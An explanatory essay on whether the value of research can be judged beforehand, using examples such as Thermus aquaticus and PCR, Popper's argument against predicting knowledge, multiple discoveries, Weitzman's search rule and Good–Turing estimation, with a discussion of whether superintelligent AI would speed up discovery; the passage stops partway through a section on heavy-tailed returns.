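# Can the value of research be judged in advance? Unknown unknowns, and scientific progress as discovery or design

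## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

In the summer of 1966, the microbiologist Thomas Brock and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, collected bacteria from hot springs in Yellowstone National Park with a grant from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. One sample contained *Thermus aquaticus*, a species that grew in hotter water than either man thought anything could survive. An enzyme from it later made the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) practical, and laboratories now use PCR to copy DNA. Could the foundation have judged the grant's value beforehand?

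According to Nautilus' *From a Pink Squiggle to the Human Genome Project* (2016), the two men were not looking for anything useful, and Freeze thought his bacterium was cute. The biochemist Kary Mullis did not introduce PCR until 1983. A reviewer in 1966 could judge whether Brock was competent and whether hot springs were a good place to study microbes, but not whether the trip would supply part of a method that nobody had thought of. The Encyclopedia of Life notes that Brock later cited the discovery as an example of the unpredictable value of basic research.

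People who fund research have to choose between proposals before the results are in, usually by estimating what each one is likely to yield. Some people in the philosophy of science and in debates about AI argue that no such estimate is possible for the most valuable research. From this they draw conclusions about how science advances, and then about how much a very intelligent machine could speed it up. The argument depends heavily on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

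### Unknown unknowns and Knightian uncertainty

Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous when he was US Secretary of Defense. At a press conference that aired on 12 February 2002 as CNN's *Pentagon Briefing*, a journalist told him that reports showed no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered with a remark about the limits of knowledge, which he later explained with examples in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. Known knowns are facts, such as that gravity makes objects fall. Known unknowns are gaps in knowledge that people know they have, as when American officials knew that they did not know the full extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Unknown unknowns are gaps that people do not know they have, and his example is the attacks of 11 September 2001.

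He had picked up a version of the phrase in the late 1990s, on a commission that studied the ballistic missile threat. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers, when they had no information about an activity, inferred that it was not happening. A research funder can make the same mistake by treating "no known use" as "no use".

*Thermus aquaticus* illustrates both kinds of unknown. Freeze remembers a visit from people at Procter & Gamble who wondered whether the organism had a use, he thinks in the detergent Tide. Whether it could improve a detergent was a known unknown, because somebody had asked the question and could test it. Its use in PCR was an unknown unknown, because none of the decision-makers had thought of it and so it was missing from their list of possible outcomes. Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on who is deciding and when. By the mid-1980s, many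 people had considered using heat-stable enzymes to copy DNA.

Economists have an older distinction that sounds similar. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. His examples include a perfect die, whose odds can be calculated without throwing it, and champagne bottles. A nearly constant share of the bottles bursts, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost, like labour. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to form such a group. A company building the first power plant of a wholly new type could list the main outcomes (the plant works, it works but costs too much, it fails) but would have no record of similar attempts from which to estimate the odds.

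Under Knightian uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The company in the example is in this position, because it knows what it is unsure about. An unknown unknown is an outcome that people have not thought of. Knight himself came close to making this distinction. After listing five ways in which people differ in facing uncertainty, he added a further factor "for completeness": events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it would hardly make sense to call them errors of judgement. The argument about research concerns welcome events of this kind.

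### Exploration, design and discovery

Exploratory research sets out to find what is there, whereas targeted research seeks a result specified in advance. Brock's trip was exploratory. He later told UW-Madison that he had wanted a simple system for basic research in microbial ecology, and that "everything fell out of that". The research Mullis's team did in the 1980s was targeted. PCR works by repeated heating and cooling, and in the early version the heat disabled the enzyme that builds the new DNA, so somebody had to open every tube and add more enzyme in every cycle. The team looked for an enzyme that would survive the heat, and found it in the sample Freeze had grown, which had been kept in a public collection of microbes.

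In design, people specify a result beforehand and work towards it by steps they choose because they expect them to lead there. In discovery, people reach a result they had not specified and see its value only once they have it. The heat-proof version of PCR was designed, but it depended on a bacterium that was discovered.

Targeted research can lead to discovery too. Marshall (2025), in *Seven basic science discoveries that changed the world*, describes how Richard Jorgensen and colleagues tried to make purple petunias more vivid by adding a second copy of the gene for the pigment, and got white flowers. They reported in 1990 that the mechanism was unclear. Eight years later Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues identified the mechanism, in which small pieces of double-stranded RNA can trigger the destruction of the messages a cell uses to build proteins. This effect is called RNA interference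 and is now the basis of a class of drugs.

Funders more often distinguish between applied research, which has a stated use, and basic research, which is meant to add to knowledge. This is a separate distinction, because basic research can also have a definite target. Clair Patterson's basic research in the 1950s aimed to find the age of the Earth, and he arrived at 4.55 billion years by measuring lead isotopes in meteorites. He also traced the lead that kept contaminating his laboratory to leaded petrol, which he had not planned to do.

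### The argument in four steps

No single text states the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers, most of whom assert only part of it.

1. The most valuable results of exploratory research are ones that nobody had conceived of when the work began.
2. Nobody can weigh a possibility that nobody has conceived of, so nobody can judge the value of such research in advance.
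3. Large advances therefore come about as they do in evolution, through many trials and a sorting afterwards, and not by design.
4. More intelligence helps with problems that existing concepts can state, but it brings unconceived results no nearer. A general problem-solving machine, one that can solve problems of any kind and so could work on science as a whole, would therefore speed up discovery less than people expect.

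Step 1 is a claim about where the value of research lies. It usually comes with the assumption that the returns to research are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. *What is the question?* (2019), by the biologists Yanai and Lercher, states the claim clearly. It says that the most interesting unknowns in science are unknown unknowns, and that the hard part of a discovery is usually finding the question. Yanai and Lercher imagine the young Einstein asking his professor in 1900 for the great open problems of physics. The professor replies that one of them is how to change the concept of time so that Maxwell's equations fit the constant speed of light. Nobody could have put this problem on a list, because anyone who could state it in that form already had most of relativity.

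Yanai and Lercher also offer some evidence by comparing five outstanding problems in the life sciences, as posed in 1997, with the five biggest discoveries of the 25 years to 2015. The first list includes the origin of life and the prediction of how proteins fold. The second consists of RNA interference, Dolly the cloned sheep, the human genome, stem cells made from skin cells, and robotic limbs controlled by the brain. They see very little overlap. The test is rough, because the 2015 list comes from a company's blog and, as they say, the human genome was the announced goal of a very large project.

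Step 2 is about arithmetic. A funder who values a project in the textbook way lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability *p* and a value *v*, and adds up the products:

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A result that nobody has conceived of has no term in this sum. That is worse than having a term with a tiny probability, which people could at least argue about. In 1966 a careful panel might have listed a sound paper on microbial ecology, a new species and a wasted summer as possible outcomes. Its sum would have had no term for anything like PCR, the rights to which later sold for about $300 million. The philosopher Karl Popper went further and offered a proof that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational means.

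Step 3 moves the argument from judging research to doing it. In evolution, mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, and the environment then removes most of them. The psychologist Donald Campbell generalized this into a theory of how knowledge grows, by blind variation (making trials that are equally likely to be made whether or not they will succeed) and selective retention (keeping the trials that pass a test and building the next ones on them). Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires a further premise, which people rarely state, that if researchers cannot judge a result's value beforehand, they cannot steer towards it.

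Step 4 applies all this to machines. It argues against a view recently stated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, that AI capable of accelerating research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Someone who accepts step 4 can grant that such a machine would be very useful and deny only that its usefulness for discovery grows in line with its intelligence.

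### Kruel's version

The blogger Alexander Kruel gave the fullest early statement of step 4 in a 2011 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people took the dangers of superhuman AI seriously. Kruel was writing about AI rather than science as a whole. He wanted to cast doubt on the intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would do so repeatedly and soon far surpass humans.

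Kruel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, opens with Rumsfeld's words about unknown unknowns, then objects to an assumption he finds in his opponents, that intelligence produces novelty in abundance. He thinks intelligence is only "an effective searchlight for unknown unknowns". A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also lie further away than the last. For an intelligence explosion to happen, each gain in intelligence must extend the light's reach much more than it increases the distance to the next discovery. Kruel sees no reason to assume that it does. He adds that each gain may also make the next one require more computation, in which case a rational machine might do better to use the intelligence it has than to look for more.

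He does not say that intelligence is no better than evolution. He grants it five advantages:

- It has goals.
- It can think ahead.
- It can jump fitness gaps. Evolution has to pass through intermediate forms that each survive, while an engineer can go straight to a design whose halfway versions would not have worked.
- It can experiment directly.
- It can observe the solutions that other agents have found and take them over.

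But Kruel asks what difference remains between the two for unknown unknowns, and answers that both "rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty". He contrasts the discovery of unknown unknowns, which he likens to random mutation, with "invention", his term for goal-directed research and development "within known conceptual bounds". Invention in this sense is close to design as described above. He thinks dramatic improvements in intelligence itself would have to come from discovery.

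Kruel points out that evolution, though blind, produced altruism, and that aircraft are still less energy-efficient and manoeuvrable than birds and insects. He adds that even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made his work possible. He also suggests that the noisiness of the human brain might be useful, because it distracts people from the path that the evidence indicates. Much of the rest of his support consists of questions, such as how much of present knowledge came from luck and how much from deliberate problem solving, and he does not claim to know the answer. He concludes only that he does not think the advantage of intelligence over evolution is large enough to put the probability of an intelligence explosion easily above 1%. Readers on the forum disputed several of these points.

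A follow-up, Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), illustrates step 4 better with the example of a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer. Expecting him to produce modern physics assumes that he could get through conceptual revolutions by brute force. Kruel objects that "unknown unknowns are not signposted".

### What would count against each step

If most of the largest results had been on somebody's list beforehand, that would be evidence against step 1. But it is hard to decide what counts as being on the list. One of the 1997 questions is "How are genes regulated in animals and plants?", and RNA interference, the first of the discoveries listed in 2015, is a way cells regulate genes. In that general sense, people had conceived of it. Yanai and Lercher would reply that such a general question gives no direction towards its answer. Stories of happy accidents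 can't settle the matter, because Marshall and others choose them for their good outcomes, and studies of hot springs that found nothing don't get written up as features.

Step 2 can be challenged in a different way, by showing that research can be valued without naming its results. Knight observed that even true uncertainties show some tendency towards regularity in groups. A funder might therefore know roughly what a thousand exploratory grants will return in total without knowing which ones will produce that return. Defenders of basic research use this kind of reasoning themselves. John Holdren, formerly President Obama's science adviser, told Marshall that basic research typically returns several dollars for each dollar spent. Evidence that expert reviewers can pick out the better proposals in advance would count against step 2 more directly, because it would apply to individual projects.

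Large advances that people specified first and then reached by planned steps would count against step 3. So would evidence that the trials are sighted, meaning that the more likely trials are also the better ones. Brock could not have foreseen PCR, but he did not choose where to sample at random. Scientific dogma held that photosynthetic life, at least, could not exist above 160 °F (about 71 °C), and he went to look at places where that limit would show. So step 3 could be false even if steps 1 and 2 are true.

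The most direct evidence against step 4 would be machines that produce new concepts, and produce them faster as they become more capable. Another objection is that even if discovery depends on luck, a machine that runs a thousand trials for every one a laboratory runs will discover more, regardless of how much its intelligence helps it choose which trials to run. A defender of step 4 then has to explain why more trials would not be enough. Kruel answers that trials in the real world depend on slow feedback from the environment. Whether step 4 is true also depends on how much speed-up people expected. If they expected a century of progress in a few years, step 4 would still be true of a machine that delivered twenty years' worth in that time, even though such a machine would be an astonishing success.

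## Is it logically impossible to foresee a discovery?

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. His target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future course, and Marxism was one of his main examples. If his argument works, it also supports step 2, because a funder who cannot foresee a discovery cannot list it as a possible outcome. No amount of expertise or computing power would help, since the obstacle would be logical.

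### Popper's argument

Popper summarised the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through its five steps, which are roughly these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
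3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism collapses, because a theoretical history is what it aims at.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

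Popper limited the argument as soon as he had stated it. It applies to events only to the extent that new knowledge affects them. He accepted that an economist can predict certain developments under certain conditions. He also accepted some unconditional predictions, such as those of eclipses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought these possible only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself.

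The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains this with the example of the internet. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been future knowledge.

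Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He had worked one out separately, and it appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concluded that no "scientific predictor", whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a machine will finish a long calculation at noon tomorrow. To give the result today, it must either do the calculation today or find a quicker route to the same answer. Either way it then has the result today, so the result is no longer a future one. If it can do neither, its answer comes no earlier than the result, which is too late for a prediction. Nor can the machine get the result early by predicting its own workings in full, because making that prediction is part of those workings and changes them. Popper extended the conclusion to groups of predictors that exchange information, and so to whole societies.

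McDonough explains the second premise differently, through Popper's belief that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud. But the proof about predictors doesn't depend on that belief. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, noted that Popper meant his argument against a calculable future to hold even if Newton's physics were entirely true. Maynard Smith also stated the point about predictors more cautiously than Popper did, as the claim that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty", which leaves open the possibility of a forecast that is only probable.

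The proof also allows for prediction by an outsider who already knows the answer. A chemistry teacher, for example, can predict what a pupil will find in an experiment. A society has no such outsider for questions that none of its members has answered, but a single funder or laboratory often has one. Much of what looks unforeseeable to one panel may be familiar to someone nearby.

### MacIntyre's wheel

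The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's idea in *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, and the first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. He then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that is essentially a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include that concept.

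The word "essentially" makes his conclusion narrower than it may seem. The idea is arguably most of the invention in the case of the wheel, but it is a small part of many other inventions. The Roots of Progress' *why did it take so long* points out that Leonardo da Vinci drew a helicopter and Charles Babbage designed a computer long before anyone had the technology to build them. Describing a helicopter did not produce one, so somebody in Leonardo's time could have correctly predicted that people would one day build them.

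MacIntyre, too, thought that some of life was predictable. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the book, lists statistical regularities among the things he thought people could predict. It also records his point that an event can be explainable afterwards without having been predictable. Histories of science are full of such after-the-fact explanations, which make discoveries look more foreseeable than they were.

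Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments both show that anyone who perfectly predicted a new idea would already have it. This rules out knowing an idea before having it, but not reaching it sooner or on purpose. Both arguments are consistent with the Stone Age forecaster setting out to find a way to move heavy loads and inventing the wheel in an afternoon. So neither supports step 3, the claim that large advances come about by trial and sorting rather than by design.

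### Is the argument true only by definition?

Philosophers have disputed Popper's reasoning for decades. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire by an institute with no sympathy for Marxism, objects directly that Popper has simply defined future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. By that definition, it argues, nobody has future knowledge now, but only because a correct prediction would no longer count as future knowledge.

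The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, Popper's reasoning doesn't show that there are things people will know later and don't know now. The essay says there probably are, but bases this on past experience rather than logic.

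This objection seems right about the short argument in the preface, but it does less damage than it appears to. Nobody in the debate about research funding doubts that people will learn new things, and if they do, it follows from the definition that the full content of those things is missing from today's lists. The objection does show that we cannot work out by logic alone how much is missing, or whether the missing part contains most of the value. That is step 1, which needs evidence about actual discoveries.

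A 2004 paper in *Synthese* defended Popper's argument against some of its critics, but concluded that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This may be because the first premise is a generalisation about what drives history, which Popper needs to hold for the future as well as the past. Funders can ignore this problem, because step 2 relies only on the claim about knowledge.

### Content, occurrence, timing and worth

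People who say that discoveries are unpredictable may mean that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be, whether a field will produce one, when it will come, or what it will be worth. The arguments apply very differently to these four claims.

They rule out foreseeing a discovery in full where its content is a new concept, but not foreseeing it in outline. The Mises Wire essay mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They knew what it would do, but its mechanism was a known unknown, in the terms used earlier.

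Both arguments are compatible with predicting that a field will produce a discovery. The prediction "Biologists will find a mechanism of gene regulation that nobody has yet thought of" is coherent, and in 1985 it would have been true. A forecaster can also predict when a discovery will happen without describing it, for example by extrapolating from how often the field has produced discoveries. Such a forecast may be bad, but it contains no contradiction.

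Worth is the difficult case, and the one that matters for step 2. People can know what a discovery is without knowing what it is worth. By 1969 Brock and Freeze had described *Thermus aquaticus* in print, but to foresee its value for PCR they would have had to foresee PCR. Popper's argument therefore applies to worth whenever the worth of one discovery depends on the content of another, but only to estimates that rely on a description of the later result. An estimate based on the average return on similar grants needs no such description, so there is no logical objection to it.

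### Neptune, Vulcan and the Higgs boson

Scientists do sometimes foresee the content of a discovery in detail. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unseen planet should be if it was pulling Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune on the first night, within about a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

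Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts more each century than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is 43 arcseconds on the modern figure, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies were orbiting inside Mercury's path. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, including during eclipses, but no such planet exists. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, explained the excess shift without an extra planet.

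Le Verrier used the same reasoning both times. Neptune was another object of a familiar kind, which existing theory could describe, but explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity that nobody was considering in 1859. He had no way of telling which kind of problem he had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had not found Neptune, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed something like the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. An astronomer who failed to see Vulcan could likewise blame the glare of the Sun.

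A discovery can match a prediction even when the reasoning behind the prediction is wrong. Science First Hand's *Future of Science* recounts how Percival Lowell calculated the position of a further planet from apparent remaining irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and how Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto close to that position in 1930. Pluto turned out to have far too little mass to have caused the irregularities, and was in that part of the sky by coincidence.

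The Higgs boson was a more successful prediction. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others published a mechanism that could give elementary particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider announced in 2012 that they had found a particle that fitted the prediction. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, or that finding it would take 48 years. But before they built the collider, physicists knew that without a Higgs boson, or something else with the same effect, their equations gave impossible probabilities (above 100%) at energies of around a trillion electronvolts. So, unusually, they could expect to learn something new in that range even if the Higgs did not exist.

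*Future of Science* draws a bolder conclusion from cases like these, that most discoveries "not only could but also should have been predicted". It sorts discoveries into four classes, from those that nobody could foresee, such as radioactivity, to those that came out exactly as predicted. Discoveries are hard to sort this way even in hindsight. Background radiation, the faint microwave glow left over from the Big Bang, appears in two of the article's classes. The confusion is understandable, because George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had published the prediction in 1948, but the radiation was still an unknown unknown to Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson when they found it by accident in 1965.

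The article also describes a way to enlarge the list of possibilities, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky called directed intuition. He wrote down the values a property could take, including the absurd ones, and asked what each would imply. Going through the possible sizes of stars led him to stars a few kilometres across, made of neutrons. This method turns some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, so it partly answers step 2. But the article concedes that picking the right possibility is still left to chance. The method is also limited to properties that somebody has thought to consider.

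### Discoveries made more than once

Two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which would be rare if discoveries were unrelated to what people already knew. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such inventions and discoveries, including calculus, oxygen, natural selection and the prediction of Neptune. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 of these "multiples" with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) argues that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that many look like the work of one person only because others gave up when they saw the result in print.

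This suggests that a discovery can be expected once the knowledge it depends on exists. Natural selection is a good test of this. Charles Darwin thought of it in 1838 and wrote a sketch of it in 1842, but did not publish. In June 1858 he received an essay containing much the same theory from Alfred Russel Wallace, who was then in the Malay Archipelago. Both men had travelled widely and seen how species vary from place to place. Both also credited Malthus, whose failed prediction McDonough uses to illustrate Popper's argument. By the middle of the century, a naturalist with this background seems to have been well placed to find the theory.

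Darwin and Wallace, however, reached the idea of natural selection twenty years apart, and it looks simultaneous only because Darwin delayed publishing. Their arguments also differed. Darwin relied heavily on the analogy with breeders who select animals, while Wallace denied in his essay that we can learn much about wild animals from domestic ones. Patrick Matthew had also published a version in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for warships, and hardly anyone noticed. If the theory was due, it is unclear whether it was due in 1831, 1838 or 1858. Even among Merton's own multiples, about a third were spread over ten years or more. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn looked at twelve people to whom historians give some credit for the conservation of energy. He thought that no two of them had said the same thing, and that their ideas became one discovery only in hindsight.

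Another reply is that coincidences happen by chance. Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The number of hands on a given apple then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, so the chance that exactly *k* people reach for it is

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The results come surprisingly close to Merton's counts.

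| People who make the discovery | Expected for 1,000 apples | Merton's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 368 | not counted |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In this model no discovery is inevitable. 368 of the apples go unpicked, and most of the others are picked by only one person. So there could be a long list of multiples even if many discoveries within reach were never made. The fit is not strong evidence for the model, since Merton did not draw his cases at random and the largest multiples are far more common than chance predicts. But the model does show that multiples alone cannot prove Merton's claim.

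Coincidences are common in the model only because it has about as many people as apples. With a thousand people and a million apples, the expected number of coincidences would be about half of one. So if chance explains the multiples, something must first have limited the discoveries within reach to a fairly small number, and that something is probably existing knowledge. Kruel's claim that intelligence relies on "dumb luck" for genuine novelty therefore needs qualifying, at least for the kind of novelty on these lists.

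However, a discovery that is within reach may be made soon or much later. The Roots of Progress contrasts the telegraph, which came very soon after physicists had worked out electromagnetism, with "ideas behind their time", inventions such as the wheel that seem to have arrived much later than they could have.

People can learn of a discovery without recognising what it will be worth. The Linnean Society of London heard Darwin's and Wallace's papers on natural selection on 1 July 1858. The following May, its president, Thomas Bell, said the society's past year had not produced any of those striking discoveries that at once revolutionise a science.

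## Can research be valued when its possible results are unknown?

When a funder can list each project's possible outcomes and their probabilities, economists can work out which project to try first. Often it is the one less likely to succeed. The same method shows how wrong a valuation can be when a single outcome is missing from the list.

### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, described the problem as Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, but she knows the fee for opening it and the probability of each possible reward. She opens one box at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found. A firm is in roughly this position when it considers several new ways of making the same product, because it will use only one of them.

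Weitzman gave each box a number, *z*, which he called its reservation price. If Pandora already held a reward of exactly *z*, she would not care whether she opened the box or stopped. Leaving delays aside, *z* solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where *c* is the fee, *X* is the reward in the box and E is the average over everything the box may contain. The right-hand side is the amount by which Pandora can expect the box to improve on *z*. The best strategy is to open the boxes in order of *z*, highest first, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the *z* of every box still closed.

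Suppose project A costs 1 and has a 0.2 chance of paying 10, while project B costs 1 and has a 0.02 chance of paying 100. Each pays nothing if it fails. Both have an expected net gain of 1. For A, 1 = 0.2 × (10 − *z*), so *z* is 5. For B, 1 = 0.02 × (100 − *z*), so *z* is 50. Pandora should try B first because its *z* is higher, even though it has a 98% chance of failing.

Starting with B is better because she can stop if it succeeds. A could not improve on that result, so she saves its cost. If she starts with A, she will go on to B even if A succeeds, because she would have only 10, and a 2% chance of gaining another 90 is worth more than the fee of 1. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, offers the same intuition, that opening the long shot first gives the searcher more information about what to do next. The advantage here is small, though. Starting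 with B is worth 1.98 on average and starting with A is worth 1.96, a difference that comes from the 2% chance of saving A's cost.

In Weitzman's own example, a firm can develop a technology called alpha, which will save it either 100 or 55, or one called omega, which has a 0.2 chance of saving it 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker to develop. By itself, alpha is worth 55.5 to the firm and omega only 19.7. Yet if the firm can develop both, it should begin with omega, because that order makes the programme worth 56.3 instead of 55.9. Weitzman concluded that low-probability, high-payoff projects should be prime candidates for early investigation.

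As an argument for exploratory research, this depends on assumptions that Weitzman listed. A firm that can afford only one project should choose alpha. If every project is a search for the same specified thing, all the prizes are equal, and the firm should start with the project that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Among projects that cost the same, one with a lower chance of success should therefore go first only if its prize is bigger.

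Pandora also keeps only one reward, whereas a science agency can use everything it finds. If A were a malaria vaccine and B a better battery, the agency would want both, because neither makes the other redundant. Each would be worth 1, and the agency would gain nothing by starting with B.

Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, relaxed this assumption and found that reservation prices are still optimal for many ways of learning. But such learning changes the probabilities of outcomes the searcher has already thought of.

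### When an outcome is missing from the list

Suppose project A has a further possible outcome that nobody has thought of, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a payoff of 10,000. Its true reservation price is then 9,000, because 1 = 0.001 × (10,000 − 9,000). The funder still thinks it is 5, so they try B first and, if B pays 100, stop without trying A.

The error is this large because only the outcomes above *z* affect its value. Pandora can always move on to another box, so it makes no difference how far below *z* the other outcomes fall. If step 1 of the argument is right, nobody has conceived of the best outcomes, so the funder's list is least reliable for the outcomes that affect *z* most.

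Gathering more evidence does not automatically fix this. In Bayesian updating, the standard method of learning from evidence, people assign a probability to each possibility, raise or lower it according to how well the possibility fits what they observe, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Updating can eliminate a possibility, but it cannot raise the probability of one that starts at zero or add one that was left off the list.

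Some economists have tried to describe how a reasonable person would add a new outcome to those already considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, use the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back, lose some ships or sink, but could not have included the discovery of a new continent. They propose that when people become aware of a new outcome, they reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so that the old ones keep their relative odds.

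For example, suppose a captain thinks he has a 30% chance of reaching India, a 50% chance of turning back and a 20% chance of sinking. He then hears that there may be an unknown continent on the way, and puts the chance of landing there at 40%. The other three chances fall to 18%, 30% and 12%, which are still in the ratio 3 to 5 to 2.

The captain can use the rule to adjust his old beliefs, but not to arrive at the 40%. Karni and Vierø admit that their theory does not predict the probability of the new event, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not specify starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help a funder, who has to choose a project before anyone has heard of the continent.

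It is also doubtful that the old odds should always stay in proportion. A continent across the route makes reaching India less likely relative to turning back, so the captain should change that ratio too. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities.

People may be familiar with two things but fail to conceive of a connection between them. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but they did not know that mosquitoes carried the disease and were breeding in the water. The use of *Thermus aquaticus* in PCR was also a connection of this kind.

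### Putting "none of the above" on the list

People who have been surprised before may expect to be surprised again. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, therefore add an outcome to the list that means "none of the above". The sum from step 2 then becomes

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ + pₓvₓ

where *pₓ* is the chance of a result that nobody has conceived of and *vₓ* is the value the decision-maker places on it.

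Their example is a choice between two medicines. One has been used for years without side effects. The other is new and did better in tests, but it may have long-term effects nobody has thought of. *pₓ* is about zero for the old medicine but not for the new one. Someone who fears the unknown may prefer the old medicine despite the tests, while someone who finds the unknown exciting may choose the new one even if its known outcomes are no better. A funder choosing between a routine measurement and an expedition to a hot spring faces much the same choice, though surprises in research are more often welcome.

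This partly answers step 2. People can give weight to results they have not conceived of, as long as they don't have to distinguish one from another. But in this theory *vₓ* expresses an attitude, which an observer would infer from people's choices. Two funders could give it opposite signs and both be rational. So a funder can put the unknown unknown on the list, but the numbers assigned to it are a matter of Knightian uncertainty unless the funder has some evidence for them.

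The funder also cannot assume that *pₓ* falls as a field matures. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, but the discoveries of atoms and the structure of DNA made people think they knew less than they had supposed.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The mathematician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate *pₓ* from past results in 1953. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War. If *N* is the number of results so far, and *n₁* is the number that were the only one of their kind, then

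pₓ ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose biologists have identified 100 microbes from a hot spring, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next microbe belongs to a species they have not yet found there is about 20 in 100. This estimate comes from treating each of the 100 in turn as if it were the next to arrive. Its species would be new if none of the other 99 belonged to it, which is true for 20 of the 100.

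This Good–Turing estimate requires neither a list of the missing species nor a guess at how many there are. It also lets a funder compare places to look. If 2 of the last 100 microbes from a second spring were the only ones of their species found there, the next microbe from the first spring is about ten times as likely to belong to a new species as the next one from the second.

It assumes that the next sample comes from the same source and method as the earlier ones. This is often false in research, because scientists build new instruments to see what the old ones missed. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind, and the biologists would get a different answer if they sorted their microbes by family instead of species.

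The bigger gap for a funder is that the estimate gives no value for the new species. The funder could use the average value of earlier new species. If that were 50, *pₓvₓ* would be 0.2 × 50, or 10. But somebody calculating the average in 1969 would have counted *Thermus aquaticus* as a microbe of no known use. Even if the funder knew what every past discovery turned out to be worth, the average may be a poor guide.

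### When a few results make up much of the total

Averages are reliable for things like human height, where no single person can change the result much. They are much less reliable for heavy-tailed distributions. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that return more than *x* is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

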